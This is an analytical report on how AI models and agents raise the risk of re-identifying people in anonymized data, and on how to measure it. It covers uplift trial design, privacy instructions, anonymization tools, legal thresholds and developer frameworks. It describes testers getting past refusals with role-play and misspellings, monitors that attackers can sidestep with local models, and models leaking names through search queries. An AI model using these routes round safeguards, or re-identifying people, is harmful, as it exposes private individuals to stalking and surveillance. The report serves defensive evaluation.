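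The recommendation followed a court case over abortion statistics. The Department of Health had refused to release small counts to a campaign group, the ProLife Alliance, in case they revealed who the women were. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the statistics were not personal data. According to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013), the department lost largely because it had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the women.

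Tudor and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which students examined records of reoffending and sentencing that the Ministry of Justice planned to put online. The students matched one record to an offender named on a local news website. The match was not unique, but it allowed some conclusions about the person's reoffending, and the publishers made the data coarser before releasing it.

For the 2011 census, Tudor and colleagues recruited 18 staff from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to act as intruders, because only people with security clearance could see the unpublished tables. They ranged from administrative officers to directors, and only two had much experience of protecting data from disclosure. Each had about three and a half hours, a laptop with 89 of the riskiest tables for an area they had chosen, a second laptop with unrestricted internet access, and up to £50 for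 paid websites. The ONS had already swapped some households with similar ones elsewhere, so a table might show one widowed dentist in an area where none lived.

The intruders claimed more than 50 times to have identified someone, and slightly under half of these claims were correct. None of the claims in which they stated less than 20% confidence were correct. The share of correct claims rose to 11% at 20–39% confidence, 38% at 40–59% and 67% at 60–79%, but fell to 47% at 80% or higher.

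The ONS considered this acceptable because its policy required enough uncertainty that nobody could trust a claim, which meant at least that most claims should be wrong. The drop among the most confident claims may be chance, given the small numbers, but people who felt nearly certain were still wrong about half the time. Some had misread a table or forgotten what they wrote on their own census form, and a few who claimed to have found themselves in the data had not.

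Almost every claim concerned someone the intruder knew. Claims about the intruder's own household or family were right 61% of the time, compared with 36% for neighbours. Intruders found it very hard to link online information to a person in the tables. Only one intruder made such a claim, and it was wrong.

Agents have since made online searching much easier, so a release that withstood people's attempts in 2011 might not withstand the same people using an agent today. However, better searching cannot reveal whether the ONS swapped a particular household. Tables with random changes should therefore protect people better than interview transcripts, where correct details are left unchanged. The protections have also changed. The ONS's *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023) describes a system that swaps between 7% and 10% of households, slightly alters about 14% of the counts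 in a typical table, and lets users design their own tables. The 2011 result is weak evidence about the safety of that system.

The regulator's wording may also describe a stronger attacker than it did in 2012, because a reasonably competent person can now use a chatbot to do much of the searching and all of the programming. An organisation that tests its data with intruders who have only a search engine is arguably testing against a weaker attacker than the code describes. Giving a model to half of the intruders, chosen at random, would update the test and also measure how much the model helps them.

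### What trials in biology got wrong

Biologists have run trials of this kind. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. It is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 provided no help.

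A task can also be too hard or too easy to show a difference. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. When hardly anyone succeeds, a trial has little chance of detecting moderate help. In the 2025 laboratory study mentioned earlier, most volunteers completed the protocol without AI, which left little room for improvement. In cybersecurity, the ARTEMIS study compared agents with professionals but did not give the professionals the agent, so it can't show how much ARTEMIS would help them.

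A pilot can prevent much of this. If people without the model identify between about 10% and 50% of the targets, the evaluation will be able to show whether the model improves or worsens their performance. If they identify none, the evaluator should choose targets who have revealed more about themselves, and then say that the results apply to people like those.

### A proposed trial

The proposed design below uses illustrative numbers and the invented hospital survey. It measures how success changes for people at two skill levels.

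The novices are managers without technical training, and the experts are professional investigators. The evaluator recruits the managers from other hospitals, so that nobody learns what a colleague wrote, and gives them the notes on each department to stand in for a real manager's knowledge. Within each skill level, the evaluator randomly chooses who gets the model. Every participant has the staff directory, the public profiles, a search engine, a spreadsheet and one hour per response. Everyone who wrote a response has consented.

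The group without the model needs supervision, because many search engines now put AI-written answers above the results and most participants have a chatbot on their phone. The evaluator should supply the computers, block AI services on them, collect phones and keep logs. The group with the model needs an hour of practice on responses that are not used in the trial. Otherwise the result will partly reflect participants' unfamiliarity with the tool, which a determined attacker would overcome in a day or two. The model should again be a version that does not refuse the task.

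Participants either name a writer or abstain, and they state their confidence in each name. Pay should discourage guessing. If a correct name earns a bonus *b* and a wrong one incurs a penalty *c*, naming someone is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). Equal amounts set this threshold at 50%, which suits a manager who can question staff afterwards. A penalty nine times the bonus raises it to 90%, but few people would take part on those terms. It is more practical to use equal amounts and apply a stricter cut-off to the stated confidence during the analysis. The cut-off has to be based on how often claims made with a given level of confidence are correct, since the census intruders' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

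The people who score the answers should not know which participants had the model. They should receive only a response number and the name given as the answer, because a participant's written reasons could reveal that a chatbot had drafted them. Participants will know whether they have the model, and those without it may try less hard. Paying for results should reduce this problem, and the logs will show whether one group gave up earlier.

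Running the model alone on the same responses is also worthwhile and costs little. If people with the model do no better than the model alone, the evaluator can test later models automatically and compare them with the stored results of the people who worked without one. This matters because a trial takes months, and the developer may release a newer model before it ends. The stored results will go out of date as search engines and public profiles change, so the evaluator should repeat the human part of the trial every year or two.

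### How many participants

The number of participants depends mainly on how small an effect the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose each person attempts one response, and let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the success rates without and with the model. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

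| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 29 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 35% | 45% | 373 |

A trial with 30 people per group would probably detect a model that quadruples novices' success but could easily miss one that doubles it. An evaluator who finds no significant difference should report the confidence interval, so readers can see how large an effect the trial may have missed.

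If each person attempts several responses, a study needs fewer people but more attempts. Some people are better at this work than others, so five attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt each by five people. If each person makes *m* attempts and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts by the same person, the number of attempts must rise by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five attempts per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% then takes about 353 attempts instead of 196 in each group, but only 71 people in each group.

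Responses differ in difficulty too. If every participant worked on the same seven responses, the trial would mostly measure how identifiable those seven writers were, however many people took part. The evaluator should spread the attempts over as many responses as possible and assign each response equally often to people with the model and people without it.

Testing whether the model helps novices more than experts takes a larger trial, because the estimate combines the errors of four groups. If the model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 40% and experts' from 35% to 45%, showing that novices gain more would take about 158 people in each group, with one attempt each.

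Experts are also expensive. To detect their 10-point gain with five attempts each, the trial would need about 135 investigators per group. At $72 an hour, their fees alone would come to nearly $100,000. An evaluator with less money could run the full trial with novices and pay a few experts to work without the model. This would show roughly how close novices with the model come to professional performance, though not how much the model helps experts. A hospital worried about its own managers needs the first answer more.

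## Testing whether safeguards and anonymization hold

A trial with a model that does not refuse shows how much an attacker could gain if every protection failed. Developers and data publishers also need to know how much danger remains when their protections work, so an evaluator should run the attack with and without the protection. Comparing the two results shows whether a low score comes from the protection or from a model that is bad at the task. In AgentDoxx, the benchmark of synthetic interviews with known answers, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting identified none of 143 interviewees when instructed to protect privacy and 95% without that instruction, so it is safe only while the instruction works. GPT-4.1 Mini without web search identified 6% with the instruction and 11% without it, so it was never very good at the task.

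When a developer restricts a model, the restrictions protect every dataset, but only from people who use that model. A publisher can also edit a dataset to protect it from every model, but cannot strengthen the edits once people have downloaded the file.

If safeguards and anonymization are tested together, protection that comes from one can be credited to the other. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess people's attributes from texts that anonymization tools had edited. They used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 often refused, which would have made the tools look better than they were. GPT-4.1 is an old model, though, so a current one that does not refuse might recover more.

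### Instructions to protect privacy

Wen and Li put their privacy instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The instruction told the model not to identify anyone, but the user still asked who the interviewee was. They tested 12 configurations on 143 transcripts, each already solved by at least one configuration. Mean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any of their edits to the text produced.

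The average combines models that obeyed with models that took almost no notice:

| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Transcripts where the person's name still appeared in search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 0.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
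| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

Across all 1,716 answers, 727 still named someone. The published accuracies imply that about 357 of those answers named only the wrong person.

The other 989 answers withheld a name, but in 37% of them the name was already in the model's search results. An evaluator who read only the answers would rate Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro as equally safe, although Gemini's searches turned up the person more than three times as often. The search record matters because the name may remain in logs that other people can read, and because the queries send details about the person to a search company. In one case, the model put the interviewee's real name in two of its eight queries and then returned an empty list.

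An answer can also reveal who someone is without naming them. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person in some detail. One included a researcher's field, two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which would probably let anyone with a search engine identify the researcher. Evaluators should check whether someone could identify the interviewee from the answer alone.

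Ko and colleagues tested a privacy instruction on InferLink, their pairs of small tables with one person in common. They also scored whether the model completed the user's task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the result before and after they added the instruction:

| Request | GPT-5, correct links | GPT-5, task score | Claude 4.5, correct links | Claude 4.5, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
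| Ordinary business question | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find a particular customer | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The instruction almost eliminated linkage by these two models, while o4-mini still found the particular customer in 20% of cases. It worked well against accidental re-identification, as Claude 4.5 linked someone in only one in 15 ordinary analyses, down from three-quarters, and still did most of the useful work. But when the user named a customer, Claude 4.5's task score fell by more than half. Some of the lost work would be legitimate, such as investigating fraud or merging a hospital's duplicate files.

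GPT-5's score of 0.82 on the same request is harder to interpret, because the user asked the model to find the customer and it almost never did. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures completion, not the quality of the work. They also counted a link only if the model identified the person during the dialogue, so the near-zero figures may miss links that a model made while running code but didn't report.

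Such an instruction protects people only when someone other than the attacker writes it. A company can add it to a chatbot for its staff, but a programmer who pays for direct access to a model usually writes the system prompt and can leave the instruction out. Developers can also train the model to refuse, which is harder to undo. Researchers have circumvented refusals too, so a refusal rate measured on direct requests overstates the protection against a determined attacker.

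### Monitoring by providers

Providers can also monitor their customers' activity for misuse and close accounts, but misuse is hard to spot because most steps of a re-identification attack resemble ordinary work. Recruiters and market researchers also summarise profiles and rank them by similarity. Zhang and Zhang found that the safeguards of commercial models reacted only to explicit requests to deanonymize someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Gemini refused to summarise the comments of 83 Reddit users because the comments contained inappropriate content, not because of what the summaries were for.

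False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million conversations a month involve matching records or looking people up, and 1,000 of them are attacks. A monitor that flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the other conversations would flag 900 attacks and 9,990 innocent conversations. Someone would have to read all 10,890, and only about 8% would be attacks.

An evaluator could test a monitor by running attacks on consenting targets from ordinary accounts, with the provider's agreement, and mixing them with legitimate linkage work. The useful results are the share of attacks flagged, the number of people identified before the first flag, and the share of legitimate jobs interrupted. The evaluator should test broker and stalker attacks separately, because a broker's thousands of similar requests stand out much more than a stalker's one long conversation about one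 person.

Detecting an attacker may not stop them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user whose messages suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with an operation against a prime minister without OpenAI's model. The wider effort used locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones, as did the surveillance platform in Mali. These cases were not tests of re-identification, but they show why evaluators should expect a state attacker to continue without the monitored model. Monitoring still gave OpenAI information about the operation that it would not otherwise have had.

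People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so no provider has to see their requests. Kimi K3 followed the privacy instruction in most of Wen and Li's tests, but anyone running it themselves can leave the instruction out. The relevant figure is then its 97.2%, which only changes to the data can reduce.

### Masking, false details and targeted redaction

Wen and Li edited the same 143 transcripts in five ways and repeated the attacks without the privacy instruction. The last column, taken from their results for each model, matters most to a publisher because an attacker can choose the best model available:

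| Edit | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names and similar identifiers masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| The same, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Identifying phrases paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Identifying phrases redacted | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

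Masking did little to prevent re-identification because the identifying information was mainly in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned together with a project and a period of years. It left most of the content intact. Wen and Li report that at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the masked transcripts. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so either no other model solved a transcript that Kimi K3 missed, or the combined figure is too low.

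Adding false details reduced the attackers' accuracy most. Every attacker failed on 44 of the 143 transcripts, but at least one succeeded on each of the other 69%. Some models detected contradictions between the false details and the rest of the transcript, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. Adding false details also makes the data inaccurate. If an edit turns a surgeon into a dentist, a researcher studying how surgeons use AI will draw wrong conclusions without knowing it.

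To redact identifying phrases, Wen and Li had a language model study the attackers' searches and mark the words that had let them identify people. They then trained a small open-weight model to find similar phrases in new transcripts. After training, 77% of the text it selected overlapped with the first model's choices, compared with 20% before. Readers can see that something has been redacted, which makes redaction more honest than adding a false detail, but the missing phrase may be the reason someone wanted the interview.

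Redaction removed about six times as much text as masking changed, so the low score after redaction does not prove that the targeting was good. A fairer test would delete the same amount of text, chosen another way. Wen and Li did not measure how useful the edited transcripts remained.

### Sanitized records

*RAT-Bench* tests anonymization tools on invented people whose characteristics follow US census data. A language model wrote a text about each person, such as a conversation with a doctor, containing one direct identifier (like a phone number) and five indirect ones. After a tool edited the text, GPT-4.1 tried to guess the identifiers. Krčo and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or if its correct guesses gave an attacker more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population, as estimated by Rocher and colleagues'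 model.

The table gives the success rate for texts that state identifiers in a standard form, state them in an unusual form, or only imply the indirect ones:

| Tool | Standard | Unusual | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking tool | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt published by Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
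| Repeated rewriting, given all 15 types of identifier | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, given five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |

Azure's good result came partly from deleting harmless text. Presidio did much worse in languages other than English. On a smaller set of texts with standard identifiers, attacks on its output succeeded 48% of the time in English and 88% in Spanish. GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both languages.

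These percentages overstate how often a real attacker would learn someone's name. Krčo and colleagues chose only people whose five indirect identifiers made them at least 90% identifiable, and the test did not require finding a public source that lists those details. The benchmark is better for comparing tools than for estimating the re-identification risk of a particular release.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who already knows three facts about a patient could find that patient's record in a sanitized dataset. They took the facts from a medical record, reworded them, and searched for the matching record. The search found the right record 79% of the time after Azure had removed personal identifiers, compared with 92% in the original data.

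They then measured how much of the original record an attacker could learn from the one the search returned. The widely quoted result is that 74% of the information remained after Azure's edits. The figure for unedited records was 85%, so the tool lowered it by only about 11 percentage points. But the patients came from medical exam questions, and the facts the attacker already knew came from the target's own record, as in the unicity studies.

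### Language models as anonymizers

The repeated rewriting in the table comes from *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024). A language model guesses personal attributes from a text, a language model rewrites the text to defeat those guesses, and the two steps repeat. In the paper's tests, this method protected people better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful. Its weak point is the list of attributes. When the list was incomplete, the success rate on standard identifiers rose from 2% to 44% (last two rows).

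Li and colleagues addressed this in AURA, which has a web-searching model look for additional risky details in each transcript before anything is rewritten. AURA then hides the risky phrases and writes less specific replacements, leaving the rest of the transcript alone. They tested it on the 53 Anthropic interviews for which their attack had found a match. To measure usefulness, they combined facts about each interviewee with findings from the interview, giving 4,758 pairs, and counted how many a language model could still recover:

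| Method | Interviewees found by GPT-5.4-mini, out of 53 | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting, eight fixed attributes | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each transcript | 7 | 76.1% |

The detailed instructions preserved more of the interview but left more people identifiable. An organisation that writes a careful prompt and checks only that the result reads well could easily choose the option that protects anonymity less.

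AURA protected better than repeated rewriting and kept more information. Li and colleagues think it protected better mainly because it searched more widely for risky details, and kept more information mainly because it replaced only the risky phrases. When both methods used the same eight attributes and the same model, they protected about equally well and AURA kept 6.4 points more information, a difference only just distinguishable from zero. Seven out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 25%. AURA offers no guarantee against stronger attackers, and Li and colleagues recommend testing a release against several models.

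Sending private text to a company's model exposes it to that company. A hospital could avoid this by running an open-weight model itself, such as the one that produced AURA's 76.1%. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model that runs on the user's own device at about 1% of the cost of GPT-4o. They report that it removes substantially more private information than repeated rewriting with models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though they measured attribute inference rather than re-identification. Privacy Filter, a small masking tool, only labels eight kinds of identifier, and OpenAI (2026) warns users in its model card not to treat it as a guarantee of anonymization.

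### German hospital letters

The best evidence that masking can work comes from German clinical text. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) combined 13 detectors, several of them language models, and replaced every name or other targeted identifier that at least one detector flagged. In 400 discharge letters from a cardiology department, the detectors together missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. An attack that compared the words around each person across documents then picked the right patient in 0.71% of 138 queries (about one query), compared with 0.48% expected from guessing. Germany's Medizininformatik-Initiative, which supports research with hospital data, reports that a language model did no better than guessing at tracing texts in which the initiative's own tool had replaced identifiers.

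Maier (2026) concludes in a blog post that "the leak is the identifier you failed to find," but most attacks in AgentDoxx succeeded even after masking. The results are compatible because the attacks differed. Maier and colleagues' attackers matched names and surrounding words or chose from a shortlist of ten people, and none searched the web. An agent that reads about someone's career and searches for a matching web page can identify that person even if masking removed every name.

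Even in the unedited letters, the same attack found the right patient only 2.73% of the time, because more than half the patients appeared in just one document and discharge letters describe everyone in much the same words. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence that the masking works. The names also weren't real, since the researchers had inserted them into already de-identified letters.

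Their results on the Enron e-mails are stronger evidence. Replacement cut the attack's success from 72% to 0.9%, or to 3.9% when the attacker could train on known examples. But the detectors also altered about 38% of the words that were not identifiers, compared with 13% in the hospital letters. *Morpheus* (2026), a study of Greek clinical text, explains that evaluators must report such losses because a tool that deletes the whole document gets a perfect score for protection.

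Maier and colleagues also asked a language model to pick which of ten names belonged to a person in a text. On the hospital letters, it did about as well as chance. On public court judgments with placeholders in place of names, it was right 34% of the time, probably because it had memorized the cases during training. Using realistic false names instead of placeholders reduced its accuracy to 11%, but anyone who knows the scheme can turn the false names back into placeholders.

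These results are somewhat reassuring for a hospital whose letters describe routine care for patients with little public presence. Patients whose illness made the news may be easier to identify, because the study left dates unchanged and these could be matched to press reports. The press reported, for example, when Governor Weld entered and left hospital. Before releasing such letters, a hospital should have a web-searching agent try to re-identify patients in a sample. The test should run inside the hospital's own secure system, and its searches should not send patients' details to outside companies.

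### Differential privacy

All the methods so far depend on guessing what an attacker will know. Differential privacy does not. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a publisher releases. In its simplest form, a randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

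With *ε* = 0.1, including someone's record makes any result at most about 11% more likely. With *ε* = 3, it can make a result up to about 20 times as likely, and with *ε* = 10, up to about 22,000 times. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows and however good future models become, which no form of masking can guarantee.

Differential privacy suits counts and averages, where a little noise does little damage. But an interview is valuable for what one person said, which differential privacy has to obscure. Xin and colleagues trained a language model on medical records under this constraint and had it write artificial records. Even at *ε* = 1,024, the share of information an attacker could learn fell from 48% to 10%. But a model answering medical questions from the artificial records was right 42% of the time, compared with 44% when it had no patient records. One artificial record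 contradicted itself, describing a normal physical examination and then tenderness throughout the back and limbs.

At *ε* = 1,024, the factor in the formula is greater than 10^444, so the guarantee gives no practical protection. The protection Xin and colleagues measured must have come from the damage the noise did to the text. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a newer model might write better records under a stricter privacy limit.

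Other methods apply the guarantee to each word separately, but the values of *ε* add up across a text, so a thousand words at *ε* = 10 each total 10,000. Li and colleagues tested one such method on their 53 interviews. At *ε* = 10 per word, no attacker found anyone, but none of the useful pairs survived. At *ε* = 140, 59.3% of the pairs survived and GPT-5.4-mini found ten people. AURA did better than that on both measures.

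For the invented hospital survey, differential privacy would be a good way to publish how many staff complained about night shifts or understaffing, but it cannot make the paragraphs they wrote both anonymous and worth reading. If researchers need those paragraphs, the hospital could let approved people read them inside a secure system without web access, as some hospitals already do with patient notes.

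## Setting thresholds that trigger mitigations

A hospital deciding whether to publish staff comments and a developer deciding whether to release a model can both measure the risk of re-identification, but each still has to decide how much risk is too much. Data publishers have legal and statistical limits. AI developers have thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, but the frameworks that the largest developers published in 2025 contain none for re-identification.

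### "Reasonably likely" means of identification

Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining de-identification* that the point of removing identities from data "is legal rather than technical." Privacy law regulates data about identifiable people and mostly leaves anonymous data alone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person is identifiable if someone could identify them using means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

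The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how to apply this test. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. A method may fall outside the test if it is impossible or illegal, or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. Illegality counts only if the law would actually stop the people concerned, and a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition. According to the EDPB, the public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the details may change.

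This test makes a dataset's legal status depend on the price of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broker would earn $50 from each person identified in a dataset, and an investigator would charge $284 per identification. The effort is disproportionate, so the data may well count as anonymous. If an agent can do the same work for $16, the broker makes a profit and the data probably counts as personal, even though it hasn't changed. Under the draft guidelines, anonymous data becomes personal again when the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the organisation controlling the data is then accountable for its processing of it. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of attacks, including the work of gathering facts from several public sources.

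Under the guidelines, an attack needs to identify only one person to succeed, so a dataset counts as anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. But the attacker must also have good reason to trust the result. In one of the board's examples, an attacker estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right but can't tell which, so the attack does not count as effective. An agent with reliable confidence labels removes this protection by showing the attacker which few guesses to believe. Recall at fixed precision therefore matches the legal test more closely than plain accuracy does.

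A dataset can also be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU agency responsible for failing banks, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), asked former shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient, since removing the names may prevent the recipient from identifying the writers. The SRB could still identify them, so it should have told them it would share their comments.

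The ruling matters for free text because the comments were people's opinions in their own words. If a language model could work out who wrote such comments from their content, a recipient like Deloitte would hold personal data. The hospital would have even less protection if it published its survey, because it would have to consider everyone who might read the responses. The EDPB lists colleagues, partners, investigative journalists, unethical companies and foreign intelligence agencies among possible attackers.

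The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in November 2025. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily count as personal just because it could be used to identify someone. The member states rejected this change in the negotiating position they announced in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). An earlier Council document describes a new article that would move the "reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the agreed position still includes wording on when someone is identifiable. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its position, so the existing definition still applied in late October.

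### Health data and the 0.09 limit

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives publishers two ways to de-identify records, and easier attacks affect the two methods differently. The first, Safe Harbor, requires removing a fixed list of details. Data that meets this standard still counts as de-identified however good attacks become, unless the publisher actually knows that someone could identify a patient from what is left. Under the second, an expert must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone using reasonably available information, and the rule doesn't define "very small" with a number. A model that collects scattered facts in minutes makes more information reasonably available, so an expert could approve a file one year and refuse it the next. For this reason, some experts put an expiry date on their conclusions.

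The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use a threshold of 0.09 for the chance of picking out the right patient in the clinical trial documents they publish. That is roughly one in eleven, which corresponds to *k*-anonymity with *k* = 11. Some data holders have accepted groups as small as three, a risk of 0.33, when sharing data with recipients they trust.

These limits depend on which details the publisher expects an attacker to use. Suppose twelve patients share an age band, sex and country, so the risk for each is 1/12, or 0.083. The trial's written case histories mention that four of them are schoolteachers. If a language model can find that detail and match it to public profiles, the risk for those four rises to 0.25, even though the table of quasi-identifiers has not changed.

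When data holders share data under a contract instead of publishing it, they often also estimate how likely an attack is:

risk = probability that someone tries × probability that the attempt succeeds

If the chance of an attempt is 0.3, the schoolteachers' risk is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, which is within the limit. If cheap chatbots raise the chance of an attempt to 0.5, the risk becomes 0.125, which is over the limit. These probabilities are invented, and the chance of an attempt is a guess in real cases too. The EDPB warns against relying on attackers' lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and people also identify others by accident. A cautious publisher would therefore set the chance of an attempt at 1.

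### Developers' thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and specify what the company must do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) lists such thresholds in a table. If a model could help novices create known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before deployment. If it could enable an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, OpenAI halts development until stronger safeguards exist. The novice threshold is a form of uplift, but OpenAI doesn't set a number for it.

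The main frameworks from 2025 set thresholds in these areas:

| Framework | Areas with thresholds or specified risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control |
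| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

None of these documents lists re-identification or surveillance, though developers revise them often and later versions may differ. All three companies restrict surveillance in their rules for customers, but those rules don't commit the companies to measuring how well a model can do it.

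The EU code leaves the most room for adding re-identification. Companies that sign the code must look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, including risks to fundamental rights, and privacy is a fundamental right in EU law. For each risk they identify, they must set measurable tiers and explain which tier would be unacceptable. A developer could therefore add tiers for re-identification without an amendment to the code. However, the risk has to be large enough to count as systemic, and a company could argue that re-identification is not.

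### What system cards test instead

OpenAI's system card for deep research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and writes long reports, describes the safety tests the company ran before release. OpenAI recognised that harmless facts from many websites can add up to an "unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. It updated its rules on personal data, added a blocklist and tested whether the agent followed the rules, using 200 prompts written by a model and 55 written by hand.

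This test measures refusals, so a perfect score would show that the agent declined the requests OpenAI had thought of, not how many people it could identify if it complied. Outside testers, who covered privacy among other subjects, got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings. OpenAI also reports in the card how accurately the agent answers factual questions about people, and treats a higher score as an improvement. In one example, the agent correctly listed more children for a well-known person than the test's answer key did. This is a reasonable measure of accuracy for public figures, but the same ability would help a stalker if the agent used it on private people.

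Anthropic has come closer to a capability test. In September 2026 it published results on linking simulated social media accounts, using 200 tasks set among invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Half of the tasks contained more than about 37,000 words of posts, which an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview assessed a sample of that size in about 11 minutes. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not measured uplift directly, and it did not say what score would lead it to restrict a model. It had added classifiers to block weapons-related requests after finding that customers were misusing Claude. Discovering misuse is a poor substitute for a threshold because people may already have been harmed by then.

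### Whether re-identification is a dangerous capability

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets five conditions for the risks it tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Re-identification clearly meets some of these conditions and arguably fails others, so they are a useful way to organise the dispute.

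Re-identification is a plausible harm and unusually easy to measure. Evaluators can recruit consenting targets and check every answer, whereas evaluators of biological risk cannot let volunteers build a weapon to see whether a model helped. The harm is also often impossible to remedy, because nobody can make a stalker forget an address or withdraw every copy of a dataset.

The main objection to including re-identification in a framework for catastrophic risks is that the harm isn't severe enough. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most re-identifications lead to embarrassment, a lost job or a scam. Some are much worse. A government may imprison a dissident it identifies, and an abusive former partner may kill the person they find. But these victims are few compared with the number of people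 a pandemic could kill, and such a framework has to exclude many serious crimes to remain usable.

The strongest reply is that states can re-identify people across whole populations. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts' time does much to protect people from intelligence agencies. If that cost falls far enough, a government could identify every participant in a protest movement instead of a few leaders. Whether this would be catastrophic depends partly on whether the framework counts the loss of political freedom as well as deaths and financial losses. Any one model's contribution is also hard to estimate, because the governments most likely to do this can hire engineers and run open-weight models.

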